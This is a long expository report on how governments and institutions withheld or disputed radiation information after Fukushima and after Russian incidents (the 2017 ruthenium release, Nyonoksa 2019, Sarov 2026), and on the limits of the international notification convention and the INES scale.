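Niino had a reasonable scientific case. Foreign institutes had already put animated maps online, some with grid squares more than 100 kilometres across, so an error of a few squares could wrongly show the plume reaching Tokyo. Even the much finer models that Japanese researchers presented at the Society's meeting that November had problems. Kondo, Satomura and colleagues (2012), who edited a report of the session, describe one that showed heavy caesium fallout in Miyagi and southern Yamagata, where measurements did not. Another group found that changing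 the time of a simulated release on 15 March by three or six hours greatly changed where the material went.

These are better reasons to print a warning on a map, or to publish several maps together so that readers can see where they differ, than to publish none. The letter also depended on the government publishing SPEEDI's results, and the public had seen none of them when Niino wrote it. He and his colleagues began to worry about this around the time they finished the letter, and pressed officials through several channels to use the data. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, also asked the government, and one of its members recalled being told, in effect, that no such thing existed.

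Power cuts kept the letter off the Society's website until 21 March, two days before the first SPEEDI map came out. It therefore cannot have stopped anyone from warning the people north-west of the plant on 15 March, and Niino said members had not been ready to run forecasts that day anyway. But a second period of widespread fallout lasted from 20 to 23 March. An analysis in the November session found that it brought more radiation than the first to the southern part of the Tokyo region and several other areas. Members had working simulations by then, and the letter gave them a reason to keep quiet.

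At the December council meeting, Atsuko Tsuji, an editorial writer at the *Asahi Shimbun*, said that the Society, in the letter that was its first public statement, had in effect told scientists not to speak. A seismologist thought the Society had been brave to say anything so quickly. Another member attributed the letter to habit, because Japanese law restricts who may issue weather forecasts and meteorologists were used to leaving warnings to the state, although no such law seemed to cover radioactive plumes.

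Toshitsugu Fujii, a volcanologist whose field had argued about this for years, drew the most useful distinction. He thought that managing a risk needs one voice but that assessing it will always involve several. Someone has to decide which road the evacuation buses take, and conflicting orders from ten professors could get people killed. But the professors need not hide their estimates of where the plume is going, and the official making the decision may need them. Fujii also thought that an agency had to become the single voice by publishing so much good data, so quickly, that people would turn to it first, because asking others to be silent no longer worked.

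Yamazawa, Kimura and colleagues (2016) point out in *Sheltering or Evacuation?* that officials said very little in 2011 and that the regulator published only some of the prefecture's early readings. If independent scientists also hold back when the government does, nobody is left to notice mistakes.

The Society largely agreed. In a June 2012 statement, Niino listed the Society's failings, including that it had used wording people could read as a limit on research and had not called for the immediate release of the SPEEDI data. In October 2014 the new nuclear regulator decided not to use SPEEDI's results when ordering protective measures. In its December 2014 recommendations, the Society objected that readings from a limited number of monitoring posts were not enough and urged officials to use forecasts as well.

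### Maps made for Vienna

The weather agency had its own forecasts. Since 1997 it had been one of the centres that compute the spread of radioactive material at the IAEA's request, according to its own report on this work, RSMC Tokyo (2011). It sent its maps to the IAEA but did not show them to the Japanese public until Edano, the government's spokesman, ordered it to in early April. Kyodo News' *Weather agency ordered to reveal data on projected radiation spread* (2011) reports Edano's account of the agency's reasons, which were that it had made the maps as reference material for the IAEA and feared that people would misunderstand them.

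The second reason had some merit, because the maps were too coarse to help a town near the plant choose an evacuation route. The first is doubtful. A set of maps that the Japan Meteorological Agency (2011) issued on 6 May includes the request form, in which the IAEA asks the centres to publish the results on their websites "as per normal procedures". If the forms sent in March had the same wording, the Japanese agency was holding back maps that the IAEA wanted published. The May maps are based on an assumed total release of one becquerel. Each has a two-sentence note, which the agency could have written in March, explaining that the map shows a hypothetical case and not measured radiation.

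### The monitoring money

The weather agency's Meteorological Research Institute in Tsukuba, about 170 kilometres from the plant, had measured radioactivity in the air and sea without a break since 1957. The main account of what happened there in 2011 is Nakayama's *Asahi Shimbun* series, *The Prometheus Trap / Order to Suspend Radiation Monitoring*. Nakayama plainly sympathises with two of the institute's researchers, Michio Aoyama, who studied the sea, and Yasuhito Igarashi, who studied the air, but also quotes the officials involved by name.

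After the first explosion, the researchers began changing their air filters every twelve hours instead of once a week, and later every six hours. The dust they collected on 15 March was so radioactive that their equipment could not distinguish the radionuclides in it. They had to move the filters further from the detector and dilute the rainwater to get results, which included 14 becquerels of caesium-137 per cubic metre of air.

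At 6 p.m. on 31 March, the last day of the financial year, the agency telephoned to say that the institute would have no money for this work from the next day. The funding was about 41 million yen ($535,000), most of which paid for staff. The institute had to tell its contract analysts not to come back.

Officials disagreed about who had decided that the weather agency should stop measuring radiation. Akane Yamaguchi, a section chief at the science ministry, said the finance ministry wanted to spend some of the government's radiation research budget on emergency monitoring around Fukushima. About half of that budget could not be diverted because it paid for checks on American nuclear submarines in Japanese ports. Yamaguchi said she had only asked the agency whether it would accept a review, and that it had agreed. Yoshiaki Hirano, who took the call at the agency, told her it could do without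 the money. But he said he had understood the call as an order to stop, and added that measuring radiation was not really the agency's job.

The order to stop spending is well documented, and the most likely explanation is that officials were hurriedly looking for cash and did not know what they were cutting. Michiaki Furukawa, a board member of the anti-nuclear group that publishes *Nuke Info Tokyo*, disagreed. In the bulletin's article *The Problem of the Meteorological Research Institute's Environmental Radiation Research*, he wrote that the authorities had "no doubt" cut the money to keep the results from the public. The details of the call are evidence against his claim. Yamaguchi had asked whether the institute's work counted as "monitoring", because the ministry could have spared it from the cut if the agency was prepared to release the data. Hirano answered that the data were part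 of continuing research and not for immediate release. If the ministry had wanted to hide the measurements, it is unlikely to have offered to keep paying for them on condition that they were released.

Aoyama and Igarashi decided to keep collecting samples and analyse them later. They changed filters at night and on their days off, and colleagues elsewhere quietly gave them supplies. A ship that the institute had commissioned to collect seawater had already sailed. The samples preserved the caesium record, but a filter left unanalysed for three months keeps less than a thousandth of its iodine-131.

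On 28 June Yuko Mori, a member of parliament from the ruling party, visited the institute without an appointment. Aoyama heard her shouting into her phone about the budget. The government decided in July to restore the money and paid 39 million yen in August. Officials said a supplementary budget had made this possible. By then the analysts had found other jobs, and a project to build forecasting models had lost its funding. Aoyama suggested wryly that "the powers that be" did not want researchers predicting where radiation would go. But the institute's scientists presented three such models at the Meteorological Society's meeting that November.

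### "Those sensational numbers"

There is better evidence of motive in the dispute over a paper. In April 2011 Aoyama, Ken Buesseler of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in the United States, and a Japanese oceanographer, Masao Fukasawa, drafted an article for the journal *Nature*. They reported up to 50 million becquerels of caesium-137 per cubic metre of seawater near the plant's drain, about 10,000 times the level in the Black Sea after Chernobyl. Thirty kilometres out, some readings were comparable with those in the Black Sea. (Furukawa's article gives concentrations a thousand times lower, probably because someone confused litres with cubic metres.)

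Aoyama's department head approved the draft. On 25 April the institute's director-general, Yuji Kano, told Aoyama to remove the comparison with Chernobyl or publish without the institute's name. Kano argued that the two cases were not alike because Chernobyl's caesium had reached the sea down hundreds of kilometres of river. Aoyama would not cut the passages, which Buesseler had written. He offered to take his own name off the paper, but *Nature* would not publish a paper that an author's employer had refused to approve.

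Kano's objection to the comparison was partly reasonable. Water beside a leaking drain will look terrible compared with water from the open sea, and a newspaper could easily have printed the figure of 10,000 and left out the rest. But the draft gave the offshore figures too, and *Nature*'s referees were better placed than an administrator to judge whether the comparison was fair. Kano had also consulted Yasuo Sekita, a planning chief at the weather agency, who shared his doubts about the comparison. Fear of the public's reaction affected the advice as well. Sekita later told the *Asahi Shimbun* that publication would have been all right in normal times, but that he feared "those sensational numbers could throw the public into a panic".

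The three scientists published a longer version in *Environmental Science & Technology* that October. Kano did not object, and said the extra explanation had removed the risk of misunderstanding. The restriction had delayed publication by about six months, while fishermen and shoppers were trying to judge how safe the sea off Fukushima was.

Other incidents are harder to interpret. In July the institute refused to let Aoyama speak at an emergency session on the accident, saying it was too late to arrange. Aoyama sat silent on stage while another scientist presented his data. The institute also kept him off a joint Japanese and American survey at sea, saying it might need him for emergency monitoring. An agency official said he had never been due to go, though the agency had told the institute to remove his name from the list of proposed participants. The two explanations contradict each other,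 although either alone could reflect ordinary bureaucracy.

### Meetings before the meeting

The prefecture's health survey, which covers doses, general health and children's thyroids, has an expert committee that meets in public. In October 2012 the *Mainichi Shimbun* reported that prefectural officials had been convening committee members privately before these sessions since spring 2011 and had asked them to keep the meetings secret. One private meeting took place shortly before the public session of 11 September 2012, at which the survey's first case of thyroid cancer was announced. According to the newspaper, those at the private meeting agreed that the accident had not caused the cancer.

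The experts were probably right that the accident had not caused the cancer, since only eighteen months had passed and the rise in thyroid cancer after Chernobyl had taken about four years. The prefecture admitted holding the meetings and ended them, but denied that it had meant to steer the discussion. Officials often brief committees in advance, and explaining results to them is harmless. Settling what the committee will say about a cancer is different, because parents watching the public session believed they were seeing experts weigh the evidence. Once they learned about the earlier meetings, they had less reason to trust the committee's conclusion.

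### The Date City papers

Date, a city north-west of the plant, gave residents badges to record the radiation they received. Makoto Miyazaki of Fukushima Medical University and Ryugo Hayano, a University of Tokyo physicist well known for explaining the accident to the public, used the results in two papers published in the *Journal of Radiological Protection* in 2016 and 2017.

The first paper compared the badge readings with radiation levels measured from aircraft. The government estimates a person's dose by assuming eight hours a day outdoors and sixteen in a house that lets in 40 per cent of the radiation, which gives (8 + 16 × 0.4) ÷ 24, or 0.6 of the outdoor level. Miyazaki and Hayano found that the badges recorded only about 0.15 of the outdoor level, a quarter of the government's estimate. The second paper projected lifetime doses of no more than about 18 millisieverts in the most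 contaminated part of the city. These findings were welcome to those who wanted people to return home, and staff of the Radiation Council, which advises the government on safety standards, included the work in material for its discussions.

In August 2018 Shinichi Kurokawa, a retired physicist, sent the journal a critique pointing out graphs and figures that were inconsistent with one another. The following January, Hayano announced that he had found a mistake in his program. It had treated one month's dose as three months' worth, so the lifetime doses were too low by a factor of three. If the same factor applies to the 18 millisievert result, it should have been about 54.

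The papers also used the records of about 59,000 people, some 27,000 of whom had not agreed to it. The Radiation Council dropped its references to the work in 2019, and the journal retracted both papers in July 2020 because of the missing consent. A University of Tokyo inquiry found no research misconduct, and a slip between one month and three is easy to make. It still went unnoticed for well over a year in a paper with consequences for policy. Kurokawa had no access to the badge readings, which are private, and could only check whether the published graphs were consistent. An independent analyst with an anonymised copy, from residents who had agreed, would probably have found the mistake much sooner. (The volunteers who measured radiation for themselves after the accident could not have helped, since they had no access to the badges either.)

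### What the thyroid screening found

In October 2011, the prefecture began scanning the thyroids of everyone who had been 18 or under at the time of the accident. The first round examined about 300,000 people and found 116 confirmed or suspected cancers, one of which proved to be benign after surgery. Kota Katanoda of Japan's National Cancer Center and colleagues later compared the cases found in the first years with the number expected from national cancer records. They calculated about 160 cases where 5 were expected, or roughly 30 times as many.

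UNSCEAR (2020) attributes the excess to the sensitivity of the scans, not to radiation, and the doses support this. At the risk per gray found in the Ukrainian study after Chernobyl, radiation would multiply the rate by 30 only if the average dose were about 15 gray, or nearly 5 gray at the top of the study's uncertainty range. The highest median dose for Fukushima's one-year-olds was 0.016 gray, which is about 300 times lower than even the lower figure and would add about 3 per cent to the rate.

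The best-known dissenter is Toshihide Tsuda, an epidemiologist at Okayama University. In 2015 he and his colleagues reported that the cancer rate in one central district was 50 times the national rate. This figure has the weakness of any comparison between scanned and unscanned people. Their comparison within the prefecture is fairer, because everyone in it had the same scan. The odds of cancer in the central district were 2.6 times those in the least affected district, which they used as the reference, but the uncertainty ran from 0.99 to 7.0, so chance could just about explain the difference. The survey also reached the districts in different years, which could affect the comparison because the disease becomes more common with age.

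The dissenters have two further arguments. First, the survey's second round found 71 more confirmed or suspected cancers, 65 of them in people whose first scan had shown at most very small lumps or cysts. This suggests that some tumours had grown quickly, though a scan can miss a tumour and thyroid cancer becomes more common as teenagers get older. Second, the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes in most of the patients who had surgery at the medical university, so some operations may well have been necessary. Neither finding shows that radiation caused the cancers, since small thyroid cancers often reach the lymph nodes in people who were never exposed.

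Other critics want less screening, because a child who has a harmless cancer removed may need hormone tablets for life. They disagree with Tsuda about nearly everything, but they agree that families need an accurate account of what the survey has found.

The published count was incomplete because it included only cancers identified in the survey's own follow-up examinations. If doctors diagnosed cancer after moving a patient to ordinary hospital care, the case was not counted. In March 2017 a charity for young thyroid patients revealed that a boy was missing from the count for this reason, although the medical university that ran the survey had operated on him. He had been four at the time of the accident, and the prefecture's experts had cited the absence of cancer in children that young as a sign that radiation was not to blame. The university searched its records and in 2018 reported eleven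 patients who were not in the count.

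## Russia, 2017 to 2026: incidents checked by monitors abroad

Outsiders usually needed data held by Japanese institutions to check findings about Fukushima, but after incidents in Russia, scientists in other countries could look for radioactive material on their own air filters. In 2017 they traced a large release to the southern Urals, although no government had reported an accident. After an explosion at the Nyonoksa test site in 2019, they had only fragments of evidence, but together these make a reactor accident likely. On 3 December 2026 a blast killed five people at the Sarov weapons centre, and nobody has shown that it released radioactive material.

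### Ruthenium and almost nothing else

On 2 October 2017, a laboratory in Milan told colleagues in other countries that it had found ruthenium-106 in the air. This radionuclide, which forms when uranium or plutonium splits, has a half-life of about a year and is normally absent from the atmosphere. Later that day, laboratories in the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway also reported it.

They shared the news through the Ring of Five, a network that began with five countries in the mid-1980s and now links laboratories in 22. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, by Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, describes it as an informal arrangement between scientists, so nobody had to wait for a government announcement. Most of the laboratories change their air filters every Monday, which helps explain why several reports came in within hours.

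These laboratories can typically detect as little as 0.1 to 10 microbecquerels (millionths of a becquerel) per cubic metre of air. The highest reading, at Zimnicea in Romania, was 176,000 microbecquerels. The filters held no other unusual radionuclides except traces of ruthenium-103, a shorter-lived form of the same element. Masson and colleagues ruled out a damaged reactor because it would have released many others. They also ruled out the ruthenium sources that hospitals use to treat eye tumours, because each holds less than 10 million becquerels and the cloud would have required some 25 million such sources.

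On 7 October the IAEA asked 43 countries for their readings and any information about a possible source. The countries sent readings, but none admitted to an accident or knew of one elsewhere.

### How to find a source from 2,000 kilometres away

The French radiation institute IRSN worked backwards from the filters, as Japanese officials had used SPEEDI to work backwards from radiation readings. But IRSN did not know where the release had happened, so its analysts had to test many places, hours and amounts to find the combination that best reproduced the readings. A place is a poor candidate if the wind from it never reached a station that found ruthenium, or if its plume should have crossed a station that found none.

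On 9 November 2017, IRSN's *Detection of Ruthenium-106 in France and in Europe* placed the most plausible source between the Volga and the Urals and estimated a release of 100 to 300 terabecquerels in the last week of September. *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium*, a later account of the same work, narrowed the location to the southern Urals. Of the nuclear plants there, Mayak, where a waste tank had exploded in 1957, fitted the readings best. The estimated release from Mayak was about 250 terabecquerels (6,800 curies), most of it on 26 September.

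Simulated and measured concentrations agreed within a factor of five for 72 per cent of the measurements. That is good agreement for a plume that crossed a continent, but too imprecise to identify one site from the winds alone. The case for Mayak therefore also depends on which plants could have released that much ruthenium with little other radioactive material.

The ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 activity showed how long ago the fuel had left the reactor, much as the ratio of cerium to strontium had dated the waste of 1957. Ruthenium-103 has a half-life of 39 days and ruthenium-106 has one of 372 days, so the ratio halves about every 44 days. On the filters it averaged 0.00027. A ratio that started at 1 would take about 17 months to fall that far, and one that started at 10 would take about 22 months. The starting ratio therefore makes little difference to the estimate, and Masson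 and colleagues put the age at two years or less.

The spent fuel was surprisingly young. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019) reports that most plants wait at least four years before they reprocess spent fuel, which means dissolving it and separating its contents. By then the ruthenium-103 would have been far too weak to detect. Mayak had a reason to hurry, because it had agreed to make a very strong source of cerium-144, which loses half its activity in 285 days, for SOX, a physics experiment in Italy. A French plant had already turned the job down. In December 2017 the leaders of SOX told their colleagues by e-mail that "unexpected problems occurred" while Mayak was purifying the cerium. Two months later they cancelled the experiment because Mayak could not make a strong enough source.

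The age estimate assumed ordinary power-station fuel. Fuel that has spent only a short time in a reactor, as is done to make plutonium for weapons, would look younger than it was. Hopp, Zok and colleagues tested that assumption in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (2020), using a few nanograms of ruthenium from air filters in Vienna. Fuel builds up plutonium while it is in a reactor, and plutonium produces a heavier mix of stable ruthenium isotopes than uranium does when it splits. The ruthenium on the filter from the week of the cloud matched that in fuel at the end of its life from a VVER, a Russian type of power reactor, mixed with some natural ruthenium. Four filters from other times contained only natural ruthenium.

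Hopp and colleagues had only one filter from the right week, but if they are right, the material in 2017 came from generating electricity, and Mayak was probably processing it for a civilian experiment abroad. Russian officials would then lack the military reason for secrecy that Soviet officials could give in 1957, when the waste at Mayak came from making bombs.

### The weather service and the nuclear corporation

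On 9 October the regional authorities in Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk ruled out any release from their territory. Rosatom, the state corporation that owns Mayak, denied any incident at its sites. On about 20 November, Russia's weather service, Roshydromet, reported "extremely high contamination" in the southern Urals. According to DW's *Radioactivity source narrowed down*, ruthenium had reached 986 times the previous month's level at Argayash and 440 times at Novogorny. Both stations are near Mayak. Rosatom repeated its denial the same day.

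The multiples make the contamination sound worse than it was, because the normal level is close to zero. The public heard about the readings some seven weeks after the filters finished collecting on 1 October. Roshydromet answers to the Russian government, though not to Rosatom, so its measurements were not independent. This makes them more convincing as evidence of contamination, since the government had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

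The Mayak Production Association said it could not be the source, arguing among other things that Romania, 3,000 kilometres away, had recorded much higher concentrations than the Urals. But the readings were not directly comparable, because the filters had run for different lengths of time. The highest Argayash reading, 46 millibecquerels per cubic metre, was an average over about five days, while Romanian stations measured several times a day. Half a day at 176 millibecquerels followed by clean air would average about 18 over five days, well below the Argayash figure. The frequent Romanian readings also showed the plume crossing the country from east to west, so it had not started in Romania.

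Mayak also argued that reprocessing would have released dozens of other radionuclides. A fire in a vat of dissolved fuel would release them, but ruthenium can form a gas, ruthenium tetroxide, which escapes while most other fission products stay behind. Physics Today reports that a pinhole in a pipe could have been enough to release the gas. Some of the ruthenium on the filters dissolved easily in water, which a leak of this gas would not explain. Steinhauser suspects that a fire or explosion also heated ruthenium compounds that the plant had already separated from the fuel. Mayak said that it had not extracted ruthenium-106 for many years, but it could have removed the ruthenium as an impurity while purifying cerium.

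Russian officials suggested that a satellite with a ruthenium battery had burned up in the atmosphere. Space agencies told investigators that no satellite was missing, and ruthenium-106 decays too quickly to be a sensible power source for one. Material falling from space would also almost certainly have reached the mountains, but mountain stations recorded lower concentrations than stations below them. On 2 October the air at Sonnblick in Austria, 3,105 metres up, held 0.17 millibecquerels per cubic metre, against 4.9 at Klagenfurt.

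Leonid Bolshov of the Russian Academy of Sciences objected more convincingly that soil around Mayak showed only low contamination. IRSN had itself calculated that a release of this size would push food over the permitted limit for some tens of kilometres. A French non-governmental group took eight soil samples just outside the restricted zone and found significant ruthenium in only one, which came from the west-south-west, on the plume's likely path. The contaminated strip may have been narrow, or most of the ruthenium may have stayed in the air until it met rain further west. Samples from inside the zone could help show whether one of these explanations is right or the source was elsewhere.

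### The commission in Moscow

Bolshov set up a commission with members from Russia and six other European countries, which met in Moscow in January and April 2018. The findings from the first meeting appear in *Meeting of the International Independent Scientific Commission for investigation of Ru-106 case*, a notice from IBRAE, the academy's nuclear safety institute. The members estimated that there had been about 100 terabecquerels of ruthenium in the air, traced it to fresh spent fuel, excluded a medical source and expected no health effects. They considered the location of the release still too uncertain to state. They also noted that Russia's nuclear regulator had inspected Mayak and another site, at Dimitrovgrad, and found nothing abnormal between August and November 2017.

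IRSN's *Detection in October 2017 of Ruthenium 106 in France and in Europe* (2018), issued a week later, likewise called an accident at Mayak only "one possible hypothesis". At the second meeting, Russian experts presented many soil measurements, which the foreign members needed weeks to analyse, according to Germany's radiation protection office, BfS (2018). Jean-Luc Lachaume, who had presented the French findings, told Physics Today that all the foreign members came to agree that the source was in the Mayak region, but that the Russian members disagreed. The commission never issued a final report.

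ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, formally asked its Russian counterpart whether outsiders could take measurements on the site, and got no positive answer. This is more telling than the Russian members' dissent. Scientists can honestly disagree about a wind model, but a plant that had released nothing would have benefited from letting outsiders sample its soil.

By June 2020 no country had accepted responsibility. The closest to an admission came in December 2017, when a senior official at Mayak went a small way towards conceding that the ruthenium could have come from there (Bellona, 2017). Lachaume thought the release would probably rate 4 or 5 on the international scale of nuclear events, on which Three Mile Island was a 5. But the IAEA assigns no rating until a country reports an event on its territory, so the release has no official rating.

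Air filters abroad cannot show what Mayak's managers knew. The managers may have missed a leak, discovered one and kept it from Moscow, or agreed with Moscow to deny it. Only the plant's records and staff could establish which.

### Small doses abroad, unknown doses nearby

Mayak said the dose to a person in the affected area was 20,000 times below the annual limit. If it meant the usual limit of 1 millisievert, that is 0.05 microsieverts. The figure is plausible for the places where Roshydromet had filters. Someone who breathed the Argayash air for five days would have inhaled about 5 becquerels. Under standard conversion factors, that is a dose of 0.04 to 0.3 microsieverts, depending on how easily the particles dissolve. Most people receive 0.3 microsieverts from natural sources in about an hour.

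The estimate does not cover anyone close to the release. IRSN said in November 2017 that an accident of this size in France would have required measures to protect people within a few kilometres. According to Bellona, Steinhauser later said that anyone directly exposed to the cloud risked "harmful doses", and Masson said that a French plant would have evacuated its workers. The most important unknown about the release is whether anyone at Mayak received such a dose. Monitoring abroad could not have protected people close to the release, because the first alert came six days after the main release.

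### Nyonoksa, August 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at the Nyonoksa military test site, near the northern port of Severodvinsk, killed at least five Rosatom specialists from VNIIEF, the weapons institute in Sarov. The Insider's *Russia tells IAEA that incident which killed five at nuclear center* (2026) says they had been testing a "new special device". *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (Hecla and Kemp, 2026) concludes that the specialists were recovering a test missile with a reactor on board, and that the reactor started an uncontrolled chain reaction.

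The best evidence that the explosion involved a reactor is a Russian measurement. Hecla and Kemp write that Roshydromet reported short-lived fission products in Severodvinsk soon after the explosion, and that the statement was later deleted. These products come from a recent chain reaction, so a battery powered by the decay of a long-lived radionuclide would not contain them. The statement may have been deleted because the result was wrong, but Roshydromet also recorded a brief rise in gamma radiation in the city, and American intelligence officials made statements that support the reactor explanation.

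The other clues are weaker. Doctors in contact with the injured told reporters that the men were contaminated with caesium-137. That fits a reactor, but caesium-137 lasts for decades and is also used in industrial sources. Norway detected iodine-131 in the days after the explosion but no other fission products. Hecla and Kemp call this suggestive but not decisive. They are right to be cautious, because in January 2017 the Ring of Five found iodine-131 across much of Europe with no known accident to explain it.

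The stations that Russia hosts for the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network might have provided better evidence, because they can detect and identify very small amounts of fission products. During the following week, stations along the plume's expected path stopped working. Hecla and Kemp say that Russia deactivated them "strategically". The stations' location and the timing make this the most likely explanation, although equipment does fail and Hecla and Kemp cite no order to shut them down. If officials did switch the stations off, this restricted information more effectively than deleting a statement, which someone may have saved, because short-lived radionuclides cannot be measured after they decay.

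Seven years later, the evidence for a reactor accident is strong, but the size of the release and the doses to the injured men and the people treating them remain unclear. The link some people have suggested between the missile and the 2017 ruthenium release now looks unlikely. A missile reactor would have released many other fission products, and Hopp and colleagues matched the ruthenium to fuel that had spent years in a power station.

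### Sarov, December 2026

On the evening of Thursday 3 December 2026, an explosion occurred at VNIIEF itself, in Sarov, a closed city about 1,200 kilometres from Helsinki. Scientists there developed the first Soviet atomic bombs.

The official account grew more detailed over the next day. According to The Insider, the institute first announced an "abnormal situation" with "grave consequences" at a site for non-nuclear production, and said there was no threat to the buildings that held fissile material. On Friday the emergencies ministry said that five employees had died, that a fire was out, and that radiation was at natural background levels (Anadolu Agency's *5 employees killed in incident with 'serious consequences' at Russian nuclear center* (2026)). The IAEA asked Russia about the accident, and Russia then replied that it happened during "experimental work involving non-nuclear explosives"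 and had no external cause.

The first statement describes a production site and the last describes an experiment, but one site could be used for both, and the statements are otherwise compatible. The explanation is also ordinary, since nuclear weapons contain conventional explosives and an institute that designs the weapons has to test those explosives.

The denial of an external cause referred to the war with Ukraine. Drones attacked the region overnight, after the explosion, and the governor reported damage to two enterprises without naming them. Nobody has confirmed a link. A drone strike would have given officials a reason to lie about the cause, but it would not have made a radioactive release more likely.

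As of 5 December, nobody had shown that any radiation was released. The Associated Press's *Blast at Russia’s main nuclear arms research center kills 5* (2026) reports that officials said no radiation had leaked, which may well be true. The IAEA said it would keep monitoring, but its account of the explosion repeats what Russia told the agency and so does not confirm the Russian readings.

Laboratories abroad could probably detect a large release from Sarov, but they could easily miss a small one. The ruthenium cloud gives a rough idea of the difference. In the same weather as in 2017, smaller releases of the same material would have produced proportionally lower readings:

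| Amount released | Zimnicea, the highest reading in 2017 | Helsinki |
|---|---|---|
| 250 terabecquerels (the 2017 estimate) | 176,000 microbecquerels per m³ | 850 |
| 1 terabecquerel | 700 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 terabecquerels | 7 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 terabecquerels | 0.7 | 0.003 |

With detection limits of 0.1 to 10 microbecquerels, no laboratory in Helsinki would have detected a release of 0.01 terabecquerels, and one at Zimnicea might have missed it too. That much radioactivity could still harm people next to the source. If the release were plutonium-239, it would weigh a little over four grams, and breathing in even a tiny part of it would be dangerous. Plutonium gives off so little penetrating radiation that an ordinary gamma detector could show a normal background a few streets away, and finding traces of it on an air filter takes slow chemical analysis. Nothing suggests that plutonium escaped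 at Sarov, but normal gamma readings alone could not rule it out. That would require testing air filters and soil from the city, which outsiders cannot enter without permission.

It is also too early to learn much from the filters abroad. Air moving at 5 metres a second takes nearly three days to travel from Sarov to Helsinki, and most laboratories in the Ring of Five will next change their filters on Monday 7 December.

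## Notification rules, independent measurement and the case for withholding

Russia answered the IAEA's questions about the explosion of 3 December 2026 at the Sarov weapons centre, but if its account is accurate, no treaty required it to. The main international rule on reporting accidents is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted on 26 September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. The convention does not cover several kinds of accident that governments have wanted to hide. Regulators, plant operators and volunteers have since filled some of these gaps. Officials still have a few good reasons to withhold information.

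### What a government has to report

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a country to report an accident only if it meets three conditions. The accident must involve a listed installation or activity, such as a reactor, a fuel plant, a waste store or a shipment of nuclear fuel. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

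The Convention does not set a threshold in becquerels or sieverts for that significance, so the government of the country where the accident happened makes the first judgement. The table shows how the conditions apply to the accidents described earlier, most of which happened before the Convention existed.

| Accident | Listed installation? | Significant abroad? | Duty to report? |
|---|---|---|---|
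| Windscale, 1957 | Yes | Arguable, since filters across Europe caught the cloud | Arguable |
| Urals, 1957 | Yes | Probably not, since the contaminated strip lay deep inside the Soviet Union | Probably not |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Possibly, and nobody could rule it out at first | Yes |
| Ruthenium cloud, 2017 | Probably | Doubtful, because doses abroad were tiny | Doubtful |
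| Nyonoksa, 2019 | Yes, if a reactor exploded | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The Soviet government could therefore have emptied more than twenty villages in the Urals without breaking the Convention.

A country that does have a duty to report must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any states that may be affected what happened, when and where, though the text sets no deadline in hours. The country must then promptly supply further information, including the cause, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, monitoring results, and the protective measures it has taken or planned. This is a good list, and it includes several items that Soviet officials made secret in July 1986. But the duty covers only data "as then available" to the government, so a country does not have to report what it has not measured.

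The Convention also does not cover what a government must tell its own people. States that receive information may use it freely unless the sender provides it in confidence. Nothing in the Convention forbade Japan's weather agency from sending forecasts to the IAEA in March 2011 without showing them to the Japanese public.

Nuclear weapons are not on the list of installations and activities, and Article 3 provides only that countries "may notify" others of accidents outside the list. The five states that had openly tested weapons by 1986 all declared that they would report weapons accidents too, but these declarations of intent are weaker than a treaty duty. The list does cover any reactor "wherever located", which should include one in a submarine or a missile.

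No article of the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident provides for inspections or penalties. The IAEA's job is to pass on the information it receives. If two countries disagree about their duties, they must consult for up to a year before either can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. A country can opt out of this procedure when it joins, as Uzbekistan did in 2025, according to *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* on Overheid.nl, a Dutch government treaty database. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* gives the number of parties as 136, including four international organisations.

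The Convention has still been of some use. Each party has to keep a contact point open at all hours, and neighbouring countries have a right to ask for more information. These provisions help most when a government wants to cooperate but is confused, and much less when it has decided to deny everything.

### A number from 1 to 7

The IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale in 1990 so that officials could explain the severity of an event quickly. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times more severe than the one below it. The country where the event happened normally chooses the rating, which is why the 2017 ruthenium release still has none.

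The scale is a poor guide to how much radioactivity escaped, because ratings are also based on damage inside the plant. Windscale and Three Mile Island are both rated 5, although Windscale released about 49,000 curies of iodine-131 and Three Mile Island about 15. Three Mile Island was rated that high mainly because half its core had melted. The scale also stops at 7, so Chernobyl and Fukushima have the same rating even though Chernobyl released between 3 and 18 times as much iodine-131, by the estimates given earlier.

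Ratings can also come too late to warn anyone. Japan's regulator rated Fukushima a 4 on 12 March 2011, a 5 on 18 March and a 7 on 12 April. The head of the French regulator said on 14 March that it was at least a 5 and probably a 6. Japanese officials may have been waiting for better estimates of the release, which is sensible for a final rating, but a family near the plant could easily have taken the 4 to mean that the danger was limited.

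### Reports that only operators read

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling because they thought the system held too much water. The reactor was running at low power, and they noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes. An engineer at the company that built the reactor wrote to colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions. The instructions had not gone out by March 1979, when the staff at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor built by the same company, made the same mistake.

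The warning from the Davis-Besse incident got lost inside a company, although no one had classified it, and the Kemeny Commission treated this as one of the main lessons of the Three Mile Island accident. Later in 1979, American utilities set up an institute to share such reports. After Chernobyl, operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which first met in Moscow in 1989. Its members exchange reports of faults and mistakes, and every few years teams of engineers from other companies inspect each plant and give their findings to its managers.

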